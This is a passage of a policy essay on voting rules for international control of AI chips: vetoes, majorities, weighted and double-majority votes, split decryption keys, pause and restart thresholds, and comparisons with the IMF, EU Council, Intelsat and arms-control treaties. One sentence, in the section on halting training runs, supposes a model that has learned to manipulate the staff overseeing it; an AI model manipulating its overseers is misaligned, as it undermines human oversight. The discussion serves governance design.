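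It is less clear that the veto killed the plan. Gromyko also wanted a ban on atomic weapons as the first step, whereas the Americans would give up theirs only after the controls were working. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. If so, they might also have rejected a plan that kept the veto. The episode is better evidence that a state in a permanent minority will refuse majority rule than that a veto would have persuaded it to join.

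### How often each state loses

Another mathematical argument for simple majority rule is that it leaves a member on the losing side least often. A member loses when the group acts against its wishes or fails to do something it wanted. The political scientist Douglas Rae posed the question of which rule minimizes such losses, and Taylor (1969) proved the result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

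If k of fifteen states want an action, taking it disappoints 15 − k states and refusing it disappoints k. Under majority rule, the council acts when k is eight or more and refuses otherwise, so it disappoints the smaller group on every question. No other threshold can produce fewer disappointed states in total.

If each of the fifteen states is equally likely to favour or oppose an action, independently of the others, each one loses 40% of the time under majority rule. That rises to 44% with a threshold of ten and to 50% under unanimity, because almost nothing passes and a state loses nearly every time it favours an action.

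Rae assumed that members' preferences were independent, as did those who generalised his result. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) point out in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that the result for the average across members holds without this assumption, provided that every win and every loss matters equally. They also show that majority rule can remain best when a common cause pushes everyone in the same direction, such as a military threat that makes everyone more inclined to spend on defence. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous might affect states in the same way, in which case majority rule could still be best.

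When states vote in blocs, the losses no longer fall equally on everyone. Suppose the fifteen states form a bloc of eight and a bloc of seven that decide independently and disagree on half of all questions. Under majority rule, the bloc of seven loses every disagreement, or half of all votes, and the bloc of eight never loses. The average state loses only 23% of votes, so by Rae's measure this looks much better than the 40% for independent states. If the threshold is raised to ten, nothing can happen unless both blocs agree. The average rises slightly, to 25%, but each bloc now loses equally often. The bloc of seven would prefer this, and a neutral designer might too.

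Majority rule works much better with three independent blocs of five. Each bloc then loses only if the other two disagree with it, which happens 25% of the time. If all three had to agree, each would lose 37.5% of the time. *Complexities of Majority Voting* argues more generally that different questions usually produce different majorities, which makes majority rule less of a problem for those who lose. But if two of the three blocs always vote together, the third loses half of all votes, just as the bloc of seven did. This was Gromyko's objection, and only voting records can show how often it would apply to AI.

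The theorem also assumes that all losses are equal, but a state whose data centres are shut down loses more than a state with no data centres gains. Schmitz and Tröger find that when members of the minority care more than members of the majority, everyone may prefer a different rule before knowing which side they will be on. Under that rule, a large majority decides the outcome, but a coin toss decides it when the majority is narrow. An enforcement system would presumably use its default instead of a coin toss, but the reason for requiring more than a bare majority is the same.

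### Rules that states can break

All of this assumes that outvoted states obey, but sovereign states often don't. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (working paper 2003, journal version 2006), Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rule is best when nobody can force a government to comply.

In the model, governments repeatedly vote on whether to do something together, and it works only if they all take part. Each government gets the same benefit, but taking part costs supporters less than that benefit and costs opponents more. No government knows in advance which side it will be on.

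If an outside authority could enforce the result, the group should act whenever the supporters' total gain exceeds the opponents' total loss. The best threshold, as a share of the members, is therefore

opponent's loss ÷ (supporter's gain + opponent's loss).

The best threshold is half if each supporter gains as much as each opponent loses, and two-thirds if each opponent loses twice as much. Unanimity is best only if supporters gain very little compared with what opponents lose. If the danger is so grave that supporters gain more than opponents lose, the formula gives a threshold below half. Maggi and Morelli set aside thresholds below half because they can be unstable, since each side can reverse the other's decision.

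If no authority can enforce decisions, an outvoted government weighs the loss it would avoid by refusing to comply against the future cooperation it would forfeit. Suppose fifteen governments are each equally likely to support or oppose any action, and each gains 0.5 from an action it supports and loses 0.5 from one it opposes. By refusing, an outvoted government avoids a loss of 0.5 now, while cooperation under majority rule is worth only about 0.05 per decision to it, because its gains and losses mostly cancel out. It will comply only if it values each future decision at least 90% as much as the one before. Governments that expect to lose office soon, or whose group seldom votes, may not value future decisions that much.

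When governments are less patient than this, the best rule is unanimity, because it never requires a government to act against its own interest. Raising the threshold from eight to twelve makes a government less likely to be outvoted, but does not reduce what it gains by refusing to comply when it is. In this model, an intermediate threshold, such as two-thirds, therefore does no more for compliance than a simple majority, though it may reassure governments when they sign.

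Maggi and Morelli also find that a group may do best to use unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority for the rest, because members are more tempted to refuse to comply when more is at stake. They compare this with the European Union, which decides most matters by some form of majority but keeps unanimity for sensitive ones such as foreign policy. An order to shut down a country's most advanced AI would be among the most sensitive decisions a group of states could make.

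Blocs make compliance harder still. Under majority rule, the bloc of seven from the earlier example gains 0.5 when it agrees with an action that the other bloc wants and loses 0.5 when it doesn't. Both cases are equally likely, so its expected gain from cooperation is zero, and it would not comply however patient it was. Maggi and Morelli did not fully model unequal members, but they suspect that the best rule would often give powerful members a veto, because such states have less to lose if cooperation breaks down.

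The treaty draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies tries to deter refusal by letting members respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. That threat might be enough to make most countries obey a majority, but it is much less believable against the United States, China or Russia.

### Enforcement by chip

If AI chips had a built-in mechanism that stopped them when eight of fifteen key-holders signed a shutdown order, the order would take effect without the cooperation of the outvoted states. Such a mechanism comes close to the outside authority in Maggi and Morelli's model, under which majority rule is usually best. Their argument for unanimity would no longer apply, at least to chips that contain the mechanism and that nobody has tampered with.

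But a state that can refuse to comply already has an informal veto, and chips of this kind would take it away. In the example with blocs of eight and seven, if nobody can enforce the majority's decisions, joint action happens only when both blocs want it. That is a quarter of the time, and the value to every state is 0.125 per decision. If chips enforce the majority's decisions, the value doubles to 0.25 for each state in the larger bloc and falls to zero for each state in the smaller bloc, so the smaller bloc's members no longer gain anything by joining.

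With hardware enforcement, the main difficulty is therefore getting states to join the system, rather than getting them to obey the rule afterward. States that expect to be on the winning side about as often as everyone else have more reason to accept majority rule, since they can trust that the others will be bound by it. But states that expect to be outvoted have more reason to demand a formal veto before they let anyone install the chips, and they should bargain harder the better the enforcement works.

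The larger bloc could pay the others to join. In this example, majority rule with enforcement is worth 2.0 per decision to the fifteen states together, compared with 1.875 if each bloc has a veto. The eight could therefore compensate the seven for giving up their veto and still gain slightly. Maggi and Morelli find that such payments make majority rule easier to sustain, but they see two difficulties. Some states will vote against actions they privately support in order to collect the compensation. The winners may also refuse to pay once they have what they wanted, and the chips could not prevent this.

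## The case for weighted votes and double majorities

Compensation or extra votes can help bring in a state that expects to be outvoted. In the treaty draft with a fifteen-member council, the ten elected members could order the United States to give up its AI chips, even if those ten owned hardly any. A weighted threshold, which counts votes of unequal size and requires a set share of the total, can make such an order much less likely without formally giving any state a veto.

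The theorem that supports simple majority rule assumes equal stakes, but weighted votes can allow for unequal ones. Suppose ten states each gain 1 unit from a shutdown and five states each lose 6. With equal votes, the shutdown passes by ten to five, although the total loss is 30 and the total gain is only 10. If each state instead has one vote per unit at stake, the shutdown fails by 30 to 10. With this weighting, the side with more at stake always wins, which minimises the total loss.

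Stakes are hard to measure, though. A state's chips are a fair measure of what it would lose in a wrongful shutdown, but if a necessary shutdown fails, people in states without chips may die too. A double majority addresses this by requiring approval from most states and from the states that hold most of the computing power, so neither the chip owners nor a large group of states without chips can act alone.

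Unequal votes may also make states more willing to contribute. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) summarises Blomberg and Broz's model of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In the model, rich countries provide more money when they get votes in return, because they gain more control over what the IMF does. A state with many AI chips might be more willing to put them under shared control if it also got votes in return.

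### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a weighted voting scheme for AI in some detail. It proposes a single US-led project to build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The中 proposal is based on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

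The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Countries would vote in proportion to their equity in the project, and companies would get no vote. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, roughly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

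Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving the US 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US could block these alone, and so could any four founders. The series argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project from real influence over a few decisions, while the US runs the project day to day. Forethought doubts that the US would accept less control.

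The US and the eight other founders together hold 67% of the equity, only a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds requirement. If the eight have equal shares, the US and five of them satisfy the founders' test but have only 61.4% of the votes, so they need another 5.3 points from the other members.

Forethought does not say what happens to companies' votes, which makes a large difference. If companies buy the whole 23% and the project counts only voting equity, the US has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds test alone. It would have the same share on the first day, before any of the 23% was sold. The only check on the US would then be the requirement that six founders agree, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement, so under that text the US could amend the treaty by itself.

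If non-voting equity stays in the total instead, it has the effect of a permanent vote against. A major decision would need 66.7 of the 77 votes that can be cast, or 87%. The same percentages therefore give the US full control or require near-unanimity, depending on whether non-voting equity counts toward the total, which is not written down.

### Six keys out of nine

If technically feasible, Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights and split the key among the founders, so that decrypting them would take at least two-thirds of the founders. This is a 6-of-9 threshold with a blocking number of four. An authorised set is any combination of key-holders whose joint consent is enough to act, and here 84 such sets have exactly six members.

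The Five Eyes hold five keys. Acting together, they can block decryption, and they need only one partner to decrypt. The four chip countries can also block decryption if they act together. If both groups vote as blocs, the 84 sets reduce to one arrangement, in which each group has a veto.

The US has no veto over decryption, because any six of the other eight founders could combine their keys. Using the model would still break the treaty, since deployment is a major decision and needs American votes. But the encryption would enforce only the six-of-nine rule, and half of the project's computing power would be outside the US. Forethought wants to split the key to guard against the US seizing the project, but the split also gives the other founders a way to go ahead without the US. A 6-of-9 key that required the US to be one of the six would match the voting rule better.

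Forethought proposes giving the data centres kill switches that "leadership from all founding members have access to". This could mean that each founder can use them alone or that all nine must act together. Forethought wants the switches in case the US takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI, so they would be useless if they needed American consent. In a note added to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought concedes that the US might not accept the switches and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. Forethought considers this less of a constraint on the US, so the original proposal probably lets each founder shut down everything.

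Giving each of the nine founders a switch that could shut down the whole project would set a 1-of-9 threshold, with no protection against one government's mistake. If each founder had an independent 1% chance per year of using its switch wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be nearly 9% per year. But without the switches, the other founders would have little leverage over the US, which can vote down any attempt to enforce the treaty against it. Being able to destroy only their own chips would protect them less, because the US could keep using its share.

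### Votes and voting power

For ordinary decisions in Forethought's scheme, whoever holds 52% of the votes has all of the power. Voting theorists measure the gap between vote share and power with the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose described in 1946 and John Banzhaf rediscovered in the 1960s. It considers every possible combination of yes voters. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal passes with that member and fails without it. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

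The sociologist James Coleman added a measure of how easily the whole group can decide, called the power to act. It is the number of combinations of votes that pass a proposal, divided by the number of possible combinations. With three members there are eight combinations, including the one in which nobody votes yes.

Suppose three blocs control an enforcement system, and A has 45% of the votes, B has 40% and C has 15%. At a threshold of 60%, the combinations that pass are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to each combination, B only to the first and C only to the second. The Banzhaf index is therefore 60% for A and 20% each for B and C, although B has nearly three times as many votes as C.

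| Votes needed | Combinations that pass | Power of A | Power of B | Power of C | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Any two blocs | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | A with either of the others | 60% | 20% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 67% | A with B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | All three together | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12.5% |

In this table, changing only the threshold takes C from equal power to none and back. States that negotiate only over the size of their votes could therefore get a result that nobody intended. The best-known real case, which Petróczy also mentions, is Luxembourg in the early Council of what became the European Union. Luxembourg had one vote out of 17, and a decision needed 12. The other five members had four, four, four, two and two votes, so the votes in favour among them always added up to an even number, never to the 11 at which Luxembourg's vote would have been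 decisive.

If the nine founders in Forethought's scheme decide separately, each has a ninth of the power over decryption, so the Five Eyes together have 56%. If the Five Eyes vote as a bloc and the other four stay independent, the bloc has 79%. The founders' collective power to act also rises, from 25% to 47%, because fewer independent parties have to agree. A designer who considered only that measure might welcome the bloc.

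### The IMF

The IMF's 191 members have unequal votes. A member's votes depend mostly on its quota, which is its financial contribution to the fund and partly reflects the size of its economy. Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* notes that major decisions can require 70% or 85% of the votes, depending on the issue. Petróczy gives the current US share as 16.49%, so no decision that needs 85% can pass without the US. Japan has the second-largest share, 6.14%, and would need allies to block such a decision.

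For ordinary decisions, which need half the votes, the American index is 23.26%, well above its share of the votes, while Japan's 5.54% and China's 5.49% are below their shares. Petróczy calculated the index at every threshold from 50% to 87% and found that power matches votes most closely at 58% or 60%, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58%, the US would have 16.94% of the power. But raising the threshold also lowers the power to act, from around 50% when half the votes are enough to 26% at 58% and 20% at 60%.

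At 85%, the index gives the US only 2.91% of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany, although only the US can block a decision alone. This is because the index is calculated as if each member voted by tossing a coin. Combinations of members very rarely reach 85% by chance, and those that do barely reach it, so losing Japan would defeat them too. In practice, nearly everyone often supports an IMF reform. Such a reform passes with 94% if only Japan objects, but fails with 83.5% if only the US does. The index can therefore be badly misleading for an enforcement system, where designers care most about who can block an action that almost everyone considers urgent. Counting the smallest blocking groups is a better way to measure that.

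The American veto has held up a recent increase in IMF quotas. In December 2023 the IMF's governors agreed to raise every member's quota by half, subject to written consent from members with 85% of quotas. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), but the US had not. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury was still working to get approval from Congress in October 2026. The Treasury supported the increase, but when a rule requires consent, a legislature's delay blocks a change just as a refusal would.

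### The EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote on laws, uses a double majority. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a decision normally needs the support of 55% of the states, which means 15 of the 27, that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. (Some sensitive subjects need unanimity.) Neither the small states nor the large ones can pass a decision alone, because fifteen small states fall far short of 65% of the population, and the seven or eight largest states have most of the people but only about half the states required.

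By itself, a double majority makes blocking easier, because opponents need to defeat only one of the two counts. In the EU, any thirteen states can block a decision. A group with more than 35% of the population can also block, but the treaty requires it to include at least four states. Without that requirement, Germany, France and Italy could block decisions on their own, because they have almost half the population between them.

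A shutdown rule could require a double majority, of computing power and of states. In an invented example, one of fifteen states has 45% of the computing power, a second has 20% and the other thirteen share 35%. If a shutdown needs only the support of states with 60% of the computing power, the two largest can order it together, and the largest can block it alone. Requiring the support of at least eight states as well means the two largest need six others to order a shutdown, but the largest keeps its veto. If any twelve states can also order a shutdown regardless of their computing power, the largest needs three allies to block it.

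Combining weighted votes with a double majority handles a lone holdout better than a plain majority or a plain weighted vote. It is less effective against blocs, because a power with three dependable allies regains its veto. It also lets twelve states with little computing power shut down the largest state's machines, which weighted votes were supposed to prevent. No choice of weights helps if two blocs hold all the votes and disagree.

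### Intelsat's changing votes

Intelsat used two different voting rules. Under the first, set out in the 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The United States had 61 of 100 votes, Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. Members were supposed to seek unanimity, but if that failed, a majority of votes was enough for ordinary business, and the United States held a majority by itself.

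Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. The largest member was the US, with 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything without the US, and the US needed 12.5 votes from them. France and West Germany together could not supply enough, because they had only 12.2.

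Under this rule, a united Europe could block any of the fourteen kinds of decision. The fifteen European members had 30.5 votes, and the only others besides the US were Canada, Australia and Japan, with 8.5 between them. But for some decisions, such as contracts and launches needed for the first satellites, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement. The US, Canada, Australia and Japan then had exactly enough votes to go ahead without Europe, which looks deliberate. The quorum was also the largest member's votes plus 8.5, so the Europeans could not have stopped a meeting by staying away.

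The rule thus let a bloc delay some urgent decisions but not prevent them. An AI enforcement system could use a similar rule, with a margin that shrinks over time, although sixty days would be far too long for an emergency shutdown.

The permanent agreement of 1971 changed the balance. Under *Article IX*, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces on its website, each member's votes depended on its use of the satellites for international calls and some domestic ones. Each governor represented one large member or a group of smaller ones. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

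Even a governor with the full 40% therefore needed three others to block a decision, just as a large EU state does today. Within seven years, the US had lost both its majority of votes and its guaranteed veto, although the 1964 agreement had been openly temporary and had promised a conference on permanent arrangements.

| System | What determines votes | Major decisions need | Can the largest member block alone? |
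|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Mostly financial quotas | 85% of votes | Yes, with 16.49% |
| EU Council | One count by state, one by population | 55% of states and 65% of population | No, at least four states |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Share of costs | 12.5 votes more than the largest member has | Yes, with 61% |
| Intelsat, 1971 | Use of the satellites | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | No, at least four governors |
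| Forethought's proposal | Equity | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Yes, with 52% |

Forethought's scheme is much closer to the Intelsat of 1964 than the Intelsat of 1971. It is also temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But Intelsat's members were renegotiating control of a telephone network. If the US had already controlled AGI for five years when the conference met, the other countries might have very little left to bargain with.

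### How many votes for how many people

Penrose argued that the obvious way to account for population, making each country's votes proportional to it, gives citizens of large countries too much influence. In his model, each country's citizens vote, and its representative then votes with the majority. A citizen changes the representative's vote only when the country's other voters are tied. If N people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of such a tie is about 0.8 divided by the square root of N.

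If each voter is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding a two-way national vote in a country of one million voters. In a country of 100 million, the chance is about 1 in 12,500. For citizens of both countries to have the same influence, the larger country should therefore have ten times as much power in the council. More generally, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. Poland's government argued for square-root votes in the EU in 2007 but lost to countries that preferred the present rule.

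Square-root votes do not automatically give square-root power, as the example with three blocs shows. The designer also has to choose a threshold at which power is roughly proportional to votes. With many members of moderate size, that threshold is usually a little above 60%, but a single very large member can prevent power from matching votes.

The main objection is that citizens do not vote independently. If a million people each tossed a coin, the yes vote would nearly always be between 49.9% and 50.1%. Real referendums are rarely that close, because parties, newspapers and events move many voters in the same direction. If the typical margin is several percentage points in countries of every size, the chance of a tie is inversely proportional to the population itself. A citizen of the country with 100 million voters is then a hundred times less likely to decide the result than a citizen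 of one with 1 million, so votes proportional to population are the fair choice after all.

The objection is at least as strong when applied to states. The Penrose–Banzhaf index assumes that states vote independently, as Penrose assumed citizens do, but allied states often don't. Petróczy's survey of earlier research includes work by Aleskerov and colleagues, who accounted for some IMF members being more likely than others to vote together. With that adjustment and a threshold of 85%, the group of countries led by the Netherlands came out as more powerful than the US. This shows how much such measures depend on guesses about who will side with whom. In the case of AI, several likely key-holders also do not hold free elections, so a rule meant to equalise citizens' influence would not achieve that there.

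### Building weights into keys

The simplest way to give a state more votes is to give it more shares of the key. Shamir suggested this in his example of a company that signs cheques. Signing a cheque takes three shares. The president holds three, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so the president can sign alone, while a vice-president needs one other person.

Finer distinctions between states' voting weights require more shares. Tuvalu has the fewest votes in the IMF, 1,477, and the US has 831,394. If Tuvalu held one share, the US would hold about 563, and there would be roughly 3,400 in all. Computers can handle this easily, but negotiators would probably want smaller numbers, and rounding to them could give some state too much power or none. If the chips count ordinary signatures, they can instead store a table of how many votes each signature is worth.

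A double majority is also easy to build. The chip can require every order to carry signatures from two shared keys. Each state holds one share of the first key, and enough states must agree to sign with it. Shares of the second key are divided in proportion to each state's computing power. To add the EU's exception for very small minorities, the designers could create a third key that works alone but needs nearly all the states.

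Weighting makes some keys more attractive to thieves. A spy who steals the shares of a state with one vote gains little, but one who reaches the site where the US keeps its 563 shares gets a sixth of the total. Storing the US shares at several sites would reduce the risk from theft and accidents but not from a change of government, since Washington would still control every site.

### When power shifts and the votes do not

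Voting weights that reflect power in one decade may not reflect it in the next. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but China still has only about 6% of the votes in the IMF. Emerging and developing economies produce 60% of world output but have 40% of the votes, and the last realignment was in 2010, according to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. The increase agreed in 2023 would raise all quotas by the same percentage, leaving each member's share unchanged.

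Reweighting is slow because the states that would lose votes have to agree to it. At the IMF, changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the US can veto any change to its own share. The IMF (2026) has adopted principles for future reviews that commit it to reducing the gaps while avoiding "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

Members unhappy with their share of the votes can set up a rival institution. The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers see China's frustration over its voting share as one reason it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it has 26.4% of the votes. A second development bank does no great harm and may do some good, but a rising power that left an AI enforcement system to set up its own would put its chips beyond the reach of the other members' keys.

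AI may also change the balance of power much faster than economic growth does. If two states start with equal computing power, and one doubles its capacity every year and the other every two years, the first will have four times as much as the second after four years. The IMF, by comparison, reviews its quotas at least every five years.

In 1971, Intelsat tied each member's votes to its use of the system, so the votes changed with traffic and members didn't have to renegotiate them. If votes on AI limits depended on computing power, a state could gain influence over those limits by building more of the machines they were meant to restrict, and it might also have a reason to exaggerate how much computing power it had. Population or economic output would be a safer basis for votes, though a government with most of the chips would probably not accept either as the only measure.

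Even when everyone agrees on new weights, old key shares remain a problem. Key-holders can issue new shares of the same key without reconstructing it, but the old shares still work together if their owners secretly keep copies. A group that had enough votes under the old weights could then keep signing orders after losing its majority. Preventing this would require a new key, and every chip would have to stop accepting the old one. If changing the chips' rules requires the existing key-holders' signatures, those about to lose influence would also have to sign that change.

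## The case for different thresholds for stopping, restarting and changing rules

The fourth view, after vetoes, majorities and weighted votes, is that the number of keys required should depend on the action. A mistaken three-day pause delays work by three days, but a mistaken permanent shutdown could end a state's AI industry, and a mistaken restart could release the system that the shutdown had contained. A short pause should therefore need few keys, and a long shutdown, a restart or a change to the rules should need more.

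A low threshold helps most when a danger is hard to see. Suppose each of fifteen states, judging independently, has only a 30% chance of recognising an early warning sign. There is a 5% chance that at least eight will recognise it and a 70% chance that at least four will. A low threshold also produces more false alarms. If each state has a 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, the chance that at least four make that mistake together is 5.6%, compared with about 0.003% for at least eight. A 5.6% error rate would be intolerable for a permanent shutdown, but perhaps not for a pause that ends automatically after three days.

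Under Maggi and Morelli's formula, the best threshold also differs between actions. With fifteen states, it is four votes if each supporter gains roughly three to four times what each opponent loses, and eleven if each opponent loses somewhat more than twice what each supporter gains.

A separate, higher threshold for restarting can also keep the two sides from reversing each other's decisions, which is the usual problem with thresholds below half. Suppose there are fifteen key-holders and stopping takes four keys. If restarting takes twelve, any group that restarts the machines must include at least one of the four who stopped them. If restarting takes only eight, any eight of the other eleven can overrule the four.

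All this assumes that a pause is reversible. A paused training run can mostly be recovered, because developers save the model's state regularly and can resume from the last copy. But pausing AI systems already in use may have effects that can't be undone. A bloc that relied little on AI could order a 72-hour pause just before invading a neighbour that relied on it heavily, and the invasion would continue after the pause ended. A low threshold for pausing is therefore much safer for chips that train new models than for chips that run hospitals or air defences.

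### Halting a training run from below

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes escalating approval in detail, though for a single project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted through one designated colleague. That colleague would be kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

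Keeping the run halted would take more senior approval the longer the halt lasted. Staff might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Moving to a new stage of development would be harder, requiring evidence from the technical teams that it was safe and the agreement of a supermajority of the board.

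Toyota's factories already work a little like this, since anyone on a production line who suspects a fault can pull a cable to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use the same power to sabotage an AI project. One alternative is to let staff only request a pause, but a dangerous AI might not leave enough time for a review. She thinks requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage from sabotage.

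A project can also dismiss an employee who keeps stopping work for no good reason. States cannot dismiss another state and have no board above them, so an international version would need another way to discourage abuse.

### Rules that expire

In Aarne and Petrie's chip design, new rules need every approver's signature, but fewer signatures are enough to extend the old ones. A clock on the device tracks when each set of rules expires. The first rules might last only a month, so that developers could fix faults quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI was changing so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

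Expiry forces everyone to update. Without it, a state could agree to stricter rules, wait for its rivals to install them, and not install them itself, which would leave it the only one still able to break them.

Suppose the approvers are three blocs, A, B and C, and the current rules expire on 31 March. A and B want a stricter limit on training runs, and C refuses. If the old rules could not be extended, all the chips would lock down on 1 April, and C could demand almost anything for its signature. If two signatures can extend the old rules, A and B sign, the chips keep running and the talks continue. C can still block the stricter limit, but it can't shut down the chips by refusing to sign.

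| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can keep them going | Who can force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one bloc | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 | Only all three together | Any one bloc |

With two signatures, A and B can still coerce C by refusing to extend the old rules unless C signs new ones that slow down the type of chip it mostly uses. Their own chips would lock down too, so C might not believe the threat. It is much more credible if A and B depend less on AI than C does, or have secretly found a way around the controls.

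If one signature were enough, C could protect itself by extending the rules on its own. But then any bloc could publicly sign a stricter set of rules and secretly extend the old set for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove remotely which rules they are running, although a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Another possibility is to keep each approver's signing key inside a protected processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to future research.

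The stakes would be lower if an expired chip reverted to Aarne and Petrie's fallback mode, a restrictive baseline, instead of locking down. If the baseline permitted most uses other than AI research, they think the chips might not need a way to extend rules. C's hospitals would keep working while its AI research stopped. But A and B would also lose less by carrying out their threat, so they might be more willing to make it.

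Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. States might start with a ban on all large computations, perhaps after a serious accident, and add exceptions as they learned what was safe. This would prevent a majority from later tightening the rules against one member, but it would also prevent anyone from tightening them if better methods made the permitted computations dangerous. Most emergency powers instead make it easier to tighten rules than to loosen them.

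### Day 31

Both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 treaty drafts let the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change some rules immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. These rules are the limits on training runs, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes last thirty days.

Suppose researchers discover that a model trained with 10^23 operations can be dangerous, and the Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23. Under the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Director-General first tries to get the fifteen council members to agree unanimously. If they haven't agreed after 24 hours, they vote. With everyone present, eight votes are enough to keep the lower limit in force after day 30, even if the United States and China both object.

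Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China both have to approve the new limit. If either refuses or hasn't decided, the limit returns to 10^24 on day 31, so the emergency power delays a blockade by a month but doesn't prevent it. Each country also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions. If that veto covers emergency changes, either country could cancel the new limit on the first day.

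The power covers "changes" to the limits, which could include raising them. Raising them would be a serious mistake, because a model trained during a month of looser limits would still exist after the month ended. Chips could be designed to accept an emergency key only for tightening the limits.

Neither clause stops the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. In the majority draft, ten of the fifteen council members could recall a Director-General who kept doing this. In the other draft, a recall would presumably need both countries, so either one could block it.

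The drafts also differ on what happens when the agency doesn't reply. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the majority draft counts thirty days without a reply as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. Scher and colleagues would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If an overworked agency failed to reply, a run would go ahead under the first draft but be delayed under the second.

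### Inspections that go ahead unless someone stops them

Some existing treaties prevent blockades by letting an action proceed unless enough members vote to stop it. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

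The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members support it, abstain or are absent.

This is about as low as a threshold can go, yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first two decades. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses the American-led missile strike on Syrian chemical weapons facilities in April 2018. Paul Walker of Green Cross, an environmental organisation, asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. A low threshold stops others from blocking an action, but at least one member must still be willing to take it.

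The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, puts the burden on those who want an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve, so 22 can block one. The treaty divides the seats among six regions, and the three largest have ten, ten and nine seats. Even if every region voted as a bloc, no two regions could block an inspection and no three could approve one.

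The inspectors report back within 25 days. Once under way, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. Extending it beyond 60 days also requires a majority vote.

The test-ban treaty also has different thresholds for changing different kinds of rule, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to run it. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all members and fails if any member votes against it. A technical change recommended by the council is approved unless a member objects within ninety days, in which case the full membership votes on it. This process can take about a year, including the 180 days before an approved change takes effect, which would be much too slow for limits on AI.

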